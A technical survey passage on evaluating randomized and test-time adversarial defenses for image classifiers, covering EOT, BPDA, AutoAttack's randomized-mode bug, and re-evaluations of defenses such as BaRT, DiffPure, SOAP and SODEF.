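Mixup Inference blends the input with other images chosen at random, classifies each blend and averages the results. If the input makes up half of each blend, blending halves the attacker's perturbation.

For each prediction, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) draws several types of transformation from a pool that includes rotation, blurring, JPEG compression, noise and color changes, picks a random strength for each, and applies them in random order. Its designers claimed that it had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

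Resizing, pruning and Mixup Inference had all fallen to adaptive attacks by 2020. BaRT lasted about three years.

### Robust accuracy when the answer varies

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) treats a randomized classifier as a function from an image to a probability distribution over labels. An ordinary classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label. Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability that one run gives image $x$ its correct label $y$. The natural extension of robust accuracy is then

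$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} p(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

the average, over test images, of the classifier's chance of being right on the worst altered version. For a deterministic classifier $p$ is always 0 or 1, and this is the usual definition. In practice, evaluators compute one altered version of each image and classify it several times with fresh random numbers. Sitawarin and colleagues, for example, report the average of ten runs.

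This definition allows the attacker only one attempt. In many settings, the attacker can send the same image repeatedly until an attempt succeeds, which is called resubmission. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65%.

The defender can reduce this by running the classifier 11 times for each query and returning the majority label. If all the wrong runs agree on the same wrong label, the vote fails only when at least six runs fail:

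$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{11-k}\approx 0.0003 .$$

That is about 0.03%, so an attacker would need about 2,300 submissions to have a 50% chance of success. But voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so if one run fails 60% of the time, the vote fails about 75% of the time.

| Chance that one run fails | Ten tries, one run each | One vote of 11 runs | Ten votes of 11 runs |
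|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 97% | 8% | 56% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% | almost 100% |

So a vote protects against lucky draws, and the attacker has to find an image that fools the classifier more than half the time. This fits an early experiment in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), which compared single runs of a noisy CIFAR-10 network with a combination of 50 runs. The combination was about 8 points more accurate under weak attacks but less accurate under strong ones.

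Lucas and colleagues call the danger of resubmission the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the results into votes of various sizes, and calculated how often a vote would be wrong. They compared the error rates with those of a deterministic version that uses the same noise every time.

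On the first try, both versions are equally accurate on average. After that, the randomized version's accuracy falls with every attempt while the fixed version's stays the same, because a fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. This happened at every vote size tested, including the 100 copies that the defense's designers had used. The finding matters most where retrying is easy, as with a filter on uploaded images. Repeated attempts can still beat a fixed defense there, since the attacker can always send a different image.

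### Averaging the gradient

To attack a randomized defense with gradients, the attacker aims to raise the average loss over the random numbers. EOT estimates the gradient of that average by drawing $m$ sets of random numbers $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ at each step. If $t_\theta$ is the random transformation, a step of PGD becomes

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}L\big(f(t_{\theta_j}(x_i)),y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

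The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If the gradient for one pixel has variance $\sigma^2$ from draw to draw, the mean of $m$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the sign, which is easy to get wrong when the true gradient is small compared with $\sigma$. If the true gradient is $\sigma/10$ in magnitude and the draws are normally distributed, a single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws gives the correct sign 62% of the time, 100 draws 84%, and 400 draws 98%.

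An attack with $k$ steps and $m$ draws per step computes $k\times m$ gradients. This is practical for a small network, but the computing time grows quickly when the defense itself is slow. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on a defense that passes each image through a generative model before classifying it. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, attacking 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards.

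### The bug in AutoAttack's randomized mode

AutoAttack's mode for randomized defenses runs APGD twice, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the untargeted DLR loss, averaging 20 draws per step. Liu and colleagues found that this mode stops too early.

The attack code counts an altered image as a success as soon as the defense mislabels it once. This rule is sound for a deterministic classifier, but against a randomized one the attack may stop at an image that the classifier gets wrong only one time in ten, when further steps would have found one that it gets wrong nine times in ten. When the evaluator reclassifies the saved images with fresh random numbers, the defense labels most of them correctly and looks strong.

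Their correction classifies each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. For three diffusion-based purifiers on CIFAR-10, it lowered the measured robust accuracy by 6 to 11 points:

| Purifier | Original randomized mode | Corrected mode | PGD, 20 steps and 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM version | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM version | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

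The corrected scores are close to or slightly below those of plain PGD with EOT, but on one purifier AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD. The bug may also explain why, in the DiffPure paper's experiments, AutoAttack's randomized mode sometimes found fewer adversarial examples than its standard mode.

Sitawarin and colleagues independently found the same behavior in a defense that uses random image transformations. Its accuracy was 89.04% without an attack and 88.62% after AutoAttack's randomized mode. Counting an image as broken if any run during the search mislabelled it lowered the second figure to 83.83%. Both estimates of accuracy under attack were far too high, since their own attack reduced it to 6.34%.

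### Most randomized defenses are not very random

EOT became the standard way to attack randomized defenses, and many researchers assumed that ordinary PGD would fail without it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by rerunning the published attacks without EOT, otherwise changing only settings such as the step size and number of steps.

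| Defense | Gradients per image with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (cropping, compression and others) | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A detector based on a statistical test | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

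Every original attack had succeeded on 100% of images, so EOT helped very little. The k-winners-take-all network is deterministic, so EOT averaged over random shifts of the image instead. Gao and colleagues found the same with a toy defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. An attack with ten steps of five draws each and one with fifty steps of one draw each both succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images.

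An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the random numbers, since each step uses a new draw and the errors partly cancel. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a consistent result that, for a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ noisy steps shrinks roughly as $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. An attacker can thus reduce the effect of the noise by taking more steps or using more draws per step.

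EOT does help when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tried to make ImageNet images be classified as chosen wrong classes under randomized smoothing with heavy noise (standard deviation 0.5, for pixel values from 0 to 1). With 1,000 gradients per image, PGD alone succeeded 34.8% of the time, while PGD with EOT, using 100 steps with ten draws each, succeeded 40.3% of the time.

### Robustness that training takes away

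That much randomness also stops the classifier from recognizing ordinary images, so designers retrain it on randomly transformed images until it is invariant to the transformations, meaning that it gives the same answer whichever one is drawn. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defense, because if the transformations no longer change the answer, attacking the defended classifier is the same as attacking the undefended one.

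The proof uses a small example in which each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around its label, which is −1 or +1. The best classifier predicts the sign of the input. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input before classification. Retraining teaches the classifier to subtract this mean, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise.

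Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy here as the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after the attack. The last column of this table comes from their formulas, with a budget of 0.5 and $\sigma=1$. The other columns follow from the same setup.

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
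| Defense, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defense, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defense, retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defense never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. It appears to help in the last column, most of all when the classifier performs worst, because the random numbers have already made the classifier get many borderline inputs wrong. The correct answers that remain are the easy ones, which are harder for an attacker to change.

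The same thing happened with real networks. Gao and colleagues put up to six of BaRT's transformations in front of a network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and took a vote over 500 runs for each prediction. Before retraining, the defense resisted many attacks but misclassified many ordinary images. Retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Retraining also made the attack much more effective against randomized smoothing, though that defense kept some robustness.

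They concede that such defenses hinder an attacker who doesn't know the transformations and can send only a few queries. This protection may be useful in practice, but a leaderboard that assumes a white-box attacker does not measure it.

### Stacks of transformations

BaRT was the hardest case because some of its transformations have no useful derivative. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and using that network in the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, since its designers could not share the code, and compared ways of computing the gradient. All the attacks used EOT, 40 steps and a larger than usual budget of 16/255.

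| Backward pass | Full BaRT | Only its differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients, with imitations only where necessary | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The designers' attack was weaker than one that treated the transformations as if they did nothing. One reason is that each imitation network computes an output pixel from input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a random crop can move a pixel much further in an image 224 pixels wide. Errors also build up when several of these networks are applied in sequence.

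They then tried to make the defense as strong as possible. They chose from a pool of 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. Under attack by standard EOT, the tuned defense kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette, a score good enough to publish.

Their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%. It made three changes to reduce the variance of the gradient or cope with it. The attack averages the network's logits over the random draws before computing the loss, whereas standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. It also gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which varies less between draws. Finally, its optimizer combines several running averages of past gradients that decay at different rates. The new optimizer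 alone would have reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without it to 51%. The strength of the attacks was closely related to the measured gradient variance.

On CIFAR-10, the tuned defense kept 29.91% accuracy under the new attack and 33.83% under standard EOT, so it does provide some robustness there. Combining it with adversarial training raised this to 41.30%, but adversarial training without randomness reached 45.30%. On Imagenette, the combination reached only 8.68%, against 37.10% for adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the combination's weaker results to the attack used in training, which ran for 50 steps, while their attack needs over a thousand to converge.

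### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is the best-known recent attempt, and was inspired by the small jumps that human eyes make. The defense makes copies of a CIFAR image at several resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4. It adds random noise, jitter, and contrast and color changes to each copy, then gives the classifier the whole stack at once.

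The defense also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves earlier layers still predicting dog. To combine these predictions, a procedure called CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no overconfident layer dominates. It then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is the third-highest of its remaining scores. An attacker therefore has to change the scores of several layers, and the layer that ranks third keeps changing during the attack.

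Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack and without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, these rose to 78% and 51%, well above the best models on RobustBench. Attacks on their model also produced recognizable images of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce something like static. This supported their results, because robust networks often behave this way and defenses that merely mask their gradients usually don't.

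Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defense with the released code and found two warning signs. The loss was full of spikes, mostly because of the defense's random numbers. The original attack also failed a test of whether it could find adversarial examples known to exist. They rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, but the attack found one for only 60% of the images.

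Their main trick was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that simpler model, and transfer the resulting images to the real defense. Each row below adds something to the one before it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
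| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, up to 100 draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this and a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so they are uncertain by a few points, but they differ from AutoAttack's by about 50 points on CIFAR-10. EOT accounts for little of the initial drop, as Gao and colleagues would predict, and CrossMax accounts for most of it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the adversarially trained versions that scored 78% and 51%, so nobody could attack them in this way.

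The first version of the refutation reported robust accuracy close to zero, but its attack contained an error, which Fort (2025) found and described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. The perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could in principle have reached 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program, which is an easy precaution for anyone who writes an attack.

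Fort still maintains that the defense has some robustness. He reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of the network, which is compatible with 13.6% for the released version. Both figures are far below the original 48%.

His other, more interesting objection is that when a correctly bounded attack succeeds, people are often fooled too. At a lecture he showed two altered images and a short list of classes, and the audience chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If the perturbation really changes what the picture shows, it is unfair to count the result as a failure. But two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful perturbations looked like anything recognizable.

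### Fixing the random numbers

If randomness makes these defenses robust, using the same random numbers on every run should weaken them. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three defenses, attacking the random and fixed versions of each with PGD. Randomized smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as the original once it combined about five noisy copies of the image. A defense that moves a noisy image towards more probable ones was almost exactly as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise.

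DiffPure was the exception. Under AutoAttack's APGD it kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three matched fresh noise. The 21-point loss is large, although Lucas and colleagues emphasize that most of the robustness survived. It seems odd that three patterns are as good as infinitely many, because an attacker who knows them can average over all three by computing three gradients per step. This suggests that changing the noise hindered the attack more than it protected the classifier, but Liu and colleagues found that purifiers of this kind depend heavily on randomness.

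Some theory supports fixing the random numbers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a classifier can draw its noise patterns once, in advance, and with high probability perform nearly as well under attack as the random original. The number of patterns it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has. Randomized smoothing does lose its mathematical guarantee when the noise is fixed, because that guarantee depends on fresh noise.

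A deterministic defense is also easier to check, because random answers make it harder to compare attacks. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions in the space of images, try every point on a grid along them, and compare the result with PGD restricted to the same directions. On an undefended network, the grid search found 98% of the images known to be vulnerable, and PGD with ten random starts found all of them. On a k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients mislead attackers, the grid search found 95%, while PGD found 63% with one start and 86% with ten.

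### Can a randomized classifier beat the best deterministic one?

The failures so far are of particular designs. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled the question as a game in which a defender picks a classifier and an attacker then picks perturbations. They proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case. To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, trains a second classifier to withstand it, and picks between the two at random for each query, usually choosing the original. Attacks on one classifier tend to fail on the other.

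The theorem assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty, $\lambda$, for each image he alters (or, in another version, for the size of the change). Suppose that the penalty is 0.3 and the defense uses its second classifier 20% of the time. An attack that fools only the second classifier succeeds 20% of the time, so its expected gain of 0.2 is less than the penalty, and the attacker leaves the image alone. Robust accuracy as leaderboards define it has no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

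Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture that chose an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and otherwise used a second network, trained on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10 it had 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack that used the exact probabilities, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, later proved that adaptive PGD gives a false sense of security against this kind of defense. If the two networks' gradients point in opposite directions, they may cancel when averaged and leave the attack with no direction to follow, even though going far enough either way would fool one network. Under their own attack, ARC, randomized ensembles were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*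 (2023) then worked out when such ensembles can help and proposed a better way to train them.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for problems with two classes, a random mixture of classifiers can outperform every classifier in the set it draws from, but some deterministic classifier outside that set always does at least as well as the mixture.

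Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "+1". Drawing a threshold $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and answering "+1" whenever $q(x)>t$ gives the same behavior. To attack an image labelled +1, the attacker makes $q$ as low as the budget allows. The resulting image is the best attack for every threshold, so hiding $t$ does not help the defender. The randomized classifier's robust accuracy is the average of the robust accuracies at the different thresholds, so at least one fixed threshold gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust.

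The argument fails with three or more classes, because the attacker can push the prediction towards more than one wrong class. Suppose three images have different labels, and any two of them can be altered into the same picture, but no picture can be reached from all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture one label, so it can protect at most one of the three images, and its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomized classifier can give each shared picture its two possible labels with equal probability. It is then right half the time on every image under attack, so its robust accuracy is 1/2.

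*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study cases with more than two classes, and concludes that randomization can matter a great deal there. This may not help much with photographs, because the three-image example needs pictures of different classes so close together that one altered version could have come from either, which is probably rare at 8/255. Fort's image of a sea that people took for a mountain would be one such case.

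## Does optimizing the input or the model at test time add robustness?

RobustBench also excludes from its rankings classifiers that run an optimization loop on each image before labelling it. People build these adaptive test-time defenses because they can respond to the particular change an attacker made to an image. A static model, whose inputs and weights stay fixed after training, has to be ready for every attack in advance. Adapting at test time has shown promise against ordinary damage to photographs, so it was reasonable to try it against attackers.

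Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine such defenses. None did significantly better than a good static model, and all took more computing time.

### What the defenses change

Croce and colleagues sort the defenses by what they alter. Input purification changes the image before passing it to a fixed network. Model adaptation changes the network instead, for example its weights or the outputs of its intermediate layers.

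Seven of the nine are purifiers, and they differ mainly in what they optimize:

- The anti-adversary, by Alfarra and colleagues, makes the network more confident in whatever label it already prefers.
- A defense by Wu and colleagues raises the loss for all the classes at once, in the hope that a wrong label gives way more easily than a right one.
- SOAP, which Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced, changes the image until the network gives it the same scores as a flipped and cropped copy.
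- AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, lowers a second network's estimate of the probability that someone has attacked the image.
- ATLD+, by Qian and colleagues, does much the same in a single step.
- A defense by Mao and colleagues makes distorted copies of the image look alike to the network, and unlike other images.
- ADP, by Yoon and colleagues, adds noise to the image and then uses a generative model to move it towards more probable images.

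The other two adapt the model. Close-loop control, by Chen, Li and Zhang, adds offsets to each layer's output so that it looks more like the output for ordinary images. SODEF, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), passes the network's features through a differential equation.

Croce and colleagues also list four building blocks of the nine defenses. All nine use an iterative algorithm, with anywhere from one gradient step to 40 or more. Seven use an auxiliary network besides the classifier, and three are randomized. Only the defense by Mao and colleagues uses external data, so its output for one image also depends on other images.

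### Why a long inner loop defeats standard attacks

SOAP's loop is PGD run in reverse. It lowers an auxiliary loss $L_{\text{aux}}$ that doesn't need the correct label:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t-\gamma\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L_{\text{aux}}(x_t))\big).$$

The sign function's derivative is 0 except where the function jumps. If the attacker differentiates this loop exactly, the purifier is therefore treated as adding a fixed pattern to the image. The gradient contains no information about how the purifier will react to the attacker's next change, and the purifier may undo that change. Rounding causes the same problem, but here it occurs at every step of the loop.

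In loops without a sign function, the attacker's gradient can vanish or explode, and the attacker has to keep every intermediate state in memory. BPDA with the identity function avoids both problems, but Croce and colleagues warn that it can get weaker as the number of steps grows.

These defenses are also hard to evaluate because they are slow. SOAP takes 518 times as long to run as the network it protects, so an ordinary AutoAttack evaluation would take more than eight months. Most designers therefore either generated adversarial examples against the static model and tested them on the full defense, or ran a short attack with a crude approximation of the gradient.

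### Nine defenses attacked again

Croce and colleagues wrote a separate attack for each defense, mostly by combining existing techniques. All figures are for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 except for close-loop control.

| Defense | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model | Inference cost | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× | Transfer from the static model |
| Close-loop control (budget 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× | BPDA |
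| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× | BPDA and EOT on a shorter loop |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× | Labels only |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× | BPDA with intermediate images |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× | Exact gradients |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× | BPDA |
| Mao and colleagues (batches of 50) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× | BPDA and EOT |
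| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× | Exact gradients and EOT |

The table's 34.5% for close-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction, because the trained models were not public. Its designers had claimed 50%, and only 11% at the usual budget. Mao and colleagues' defense processes 512 images at a time, and Croce and colleagues cut this to 50 to fit the evaluation on one GPU, which may have weakened the defense. Their version matched the original under the original attacks (63.9% against a reported 63.83%), so the change probably didn't matter much.

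Five of the defenses started from a static model that was already robust. None improved its robustness, and four came out slightly worse. I would not make much of the smallest losses, since they are one or two points on samples of about 1,000 images and the static and defended models faced different attacks. Wu and colleagues' defense, for instance, lost two points on one network but matched the static model on two others (59.2% against 59.2%, and 45.2% against 45.0%). The evidence that these defenses add no robustness is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce it.

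The other four started from models with little or no robustness. Only ADP gained much, from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarial training gives more than that without extra computation at test time.

ADP's original evaluation used an unnecessary approximation. The defense adds noise to the image, makes ten updates with a generative model, repeats this ten times and averages the predictions. Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy against their strongest attack, which combined EOT with BPDA, using the identity function in place of the purifier. But ADP's updates are ordinary forward passes of a network, so an attacker can differentiate through them. Croce and colleagues did this, with 200 random draws at each of ten steps, and got 33.7%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) later got 33.48% using plain PGD with EOT, while AutoAttack left accuracy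 at 59.53%.

The designers of close-loop control argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible, partly because nobody could compute the gradient of the optimization that chooses the offsets. Croce and colleagues avoided computing that gradient by running the optimization, holding the resulting offsets fixed, and differentiating only the final pass through the network. This approximation lowered accuracy under the same 20-step PGD from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

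### The anti-adversary cannot move the boundary

For each image, the anti-adversary takes the network's predicted label, changes the image in two gradient steps to increase the network's confidence in that label, and classifies the result.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat until the network scores "cat" at 2.0 and "dog" at 1.9. The defense adjusts the picture so that "cat" gets perhaps 15 and "dog" 1. The cross-entropy loss is now almost 0 and its gradient is useless. Square Attack does no better, because it relies on the same inflated scores, which don't show which of its random changes helped.

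But the cat image is still just as close to being classified as a dog. If the attacker changes it a little more, the network initially labels it "dog", and the defense then makes that prediction very confident. Raising a classifier's confidence in its label doesn't change the label, so the defended and undefended classifiers label every image the same way, apart from rare numerical errors, and their true robust accuracy is the same.

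Alfarra and colleagues knew that adversarial examples for the static model would also fool the defended one, but their 79.2% accuracy excludes transfer attacks. They also tried attacks that use only the predicted label, and measured 86.0% accuracy with and without the defense. That is close to the network's 88.0% on unaltered images, so the attack had probably made little progress. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a more efficient attack of the same kind, with 10,000 queries per image. Accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defense. APGD on the static model lowered both figures to 63.7%.

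This evaluation needs very little from the attacker. RayS doesn't use the network's weights, its gradients or even its scores.

### Attacking SOAP's intermediate images

SOAP relies on the network being good at a second task that needs no labels, which is to give similar scores to two versions of the same image. The network learns this task alongside classification during training. Shi and colleagues expected an attack on the classification to reduce the agreement between these scores too, so that restoring the agreement would also restore the correct label.

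At test time, SOAP takes five steps to reduce the disagreement. The attacker's budget is unknown, so SOAP repeats these steps for eleven purification budgets and keeps the result with the lowest loss. This takes 110 forward and backward passes before SOAP classifies the image. Shi and colleagues described the added time as "practically negligible per sample", which is hard to reconcile with a measured slowdown of 518 times.

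In the original results, a 20-step attack on the smaller network was slightly less effective than a one-step attack, leaving 51.42% accuracy instead of 51.02%, which is a common sign of masked gradients.

Shi and colleagues did try an attacker who knows about the defense. He maximizes

$$L_{\text{cls}}(x)-\beta L_{\text{aux}}(x),$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, so that he looks for images that fool the classifier without disturbing the second task. SOAP did no worse against this attack, and often better, whichever value of $\beta$ they chose. They concluded that knowledge of the defense gives the attacker no straightforward advantage. But both losses are computed on the image that the attacker sends, and he never runs the purifier to see what the classifier will receive.

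Croce and colleagues ran it at every step. With ordinary BPDA, they would have taken the gradient at the final purified image and applied it to the original. Instead, they averaged the gradients at the intermediate images that the purifier passes through:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\nabla_{x_t}L_{\text{cls}}(x_t).$$

This pushes the whole path towards the wrong label, so the purifier has no good image to stop at. After 1,000 iterations, SOAP's accuracy was only 3.7%, compared with 0% for the network without purification, and SOAP was 518 times slower.

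### Failed attacks that come back as clean images

Several designers tested their defenses by running AutoAttack on the static model and passing the resulting images to the full defense. This test is less demanding than it looks, because AutoAttack's software returns the original image if the static model already mislabels it or if the attack fails.

The static model behind SODEF correctly classifies 85.48% of unaltered images and 53.69% under AutoAttack. The attack therefore alters only about 32% of the images, and the defense receives the other 68% unaltered.

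The defense can hardly score badly on such a test. It receives clean copies of all the images on which the static model is robust, and it labels nearly all of them correctly. Its score therefore starts at about the static model's robust accuracy, and every altered image it gets right raises that score. Many altered images are easy to get right, because AutoAttack stops once the label changes, even if the margin is narrow, so a small adjustment can push the image back across the boundary.

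The remedy is to keep the perturbation that raised the loss most, even if it did not fool the static model. Croce and colleagues made this change for three defenses:

| Defense | Transfer with clean copies | Transfer with perturbed images only | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 60.9% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 69.2% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 67.0% | 63.9% | 59.4% |

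The original papers showed signs of this problem. Wu and colleagues reported that plain PGD was often more effective than AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD. Mao and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 64.64% under PGD and 67.79% under AutoAttack.

Removing the clean copies isn't enough by itself. The defenses in the last two rows still seemed to gain three or four points until Croce and colleagues attacked the full defense.

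### SODEF and its gradient

SODEF was one of the two entries that RobustBench flagged as unreliable. It is also the defense with the most theory behind it. An ordinary network extracts a list of features $z$ from the image, and the defense then moves these features according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z)$$

for a fixed time $T$, usually 5, before the last layer reads off the label. An equilibrium is a point where $f(z)=0$, so features that start there stay there. It is stable if nearby features drift towards it. A small perturbation of the features then dies out, as it would in a noise filter.

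An equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at that point has a negative real part. Eigenvalues take a lot of computation to control during training, so Kang and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition, that every diagonal entry of the matrix is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. Their training loss encourages this and also rewards features that start close to an equilibrium. To keep the classes' equilibria apart, they fix the last layer so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible.

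The theory covers only perturbations that are small when they reach the differential equation, but the network in front can turn a change of 8/255 per pixel into a feature change large enough to move the features into another class's neighborhood. Kang and colleagues also prove that if the features are spread continuously over some region, no $f$ can make all of them stable equilibria. They can show only that each class contains at least one stable equilibrium.

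The block that shrinks perturbations also shrinks the attacker's gradient. In the simplest case, $dz/dt=-z$, a disturbance of size 1 falls to $e^{-5}\approx 0.007$ after five units of time and to 0.00005 after ten. With perfect arithmetic, PGD could still use the gradient's sign, but a numerical solver makes errors that can easily be larger than such a small gradient. One of Kang and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. On CIFAR-100, with a limit on the overall length of the change, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33% at integration time $T=6$, 30.66% at $T=7$ and 78.80% at $T=8$. They read the rise as a benefit of longer integration, but a jump this large and sudden looks to me more like the point at which the gradient attacks stopped working.

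Their CIFAR-10 results under the separate parts of AutoAttack are also suspicious:

| Attack | Static model | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks against the static model but the strongest against SODEF. It uses no gradients, while the other three do, and Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a warning sign. At a larger budget, adversarial examples from a different network lowered accuracy from 55.59% to 34%, and Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason.

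The transfer attack by Croce and colleagues, which reduced SODEF to 52.2%, avoids the differential equation, whereas Lee and Kim computed gradients through it. The usual way to do this is the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. Its gradients are exact in theory, but in practice they depend on how accurately the solver retraces the path. Lee and Kim instead differentiated the steps the solver had actually taken, which needs more memory. SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with the direct ones, compared with 53.69% for the network without SODEF. So the added block reduced robustness by about four points, and the original gain of four points came from the way the software computed the gradient.

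### AID-purifier on strong and weak networks

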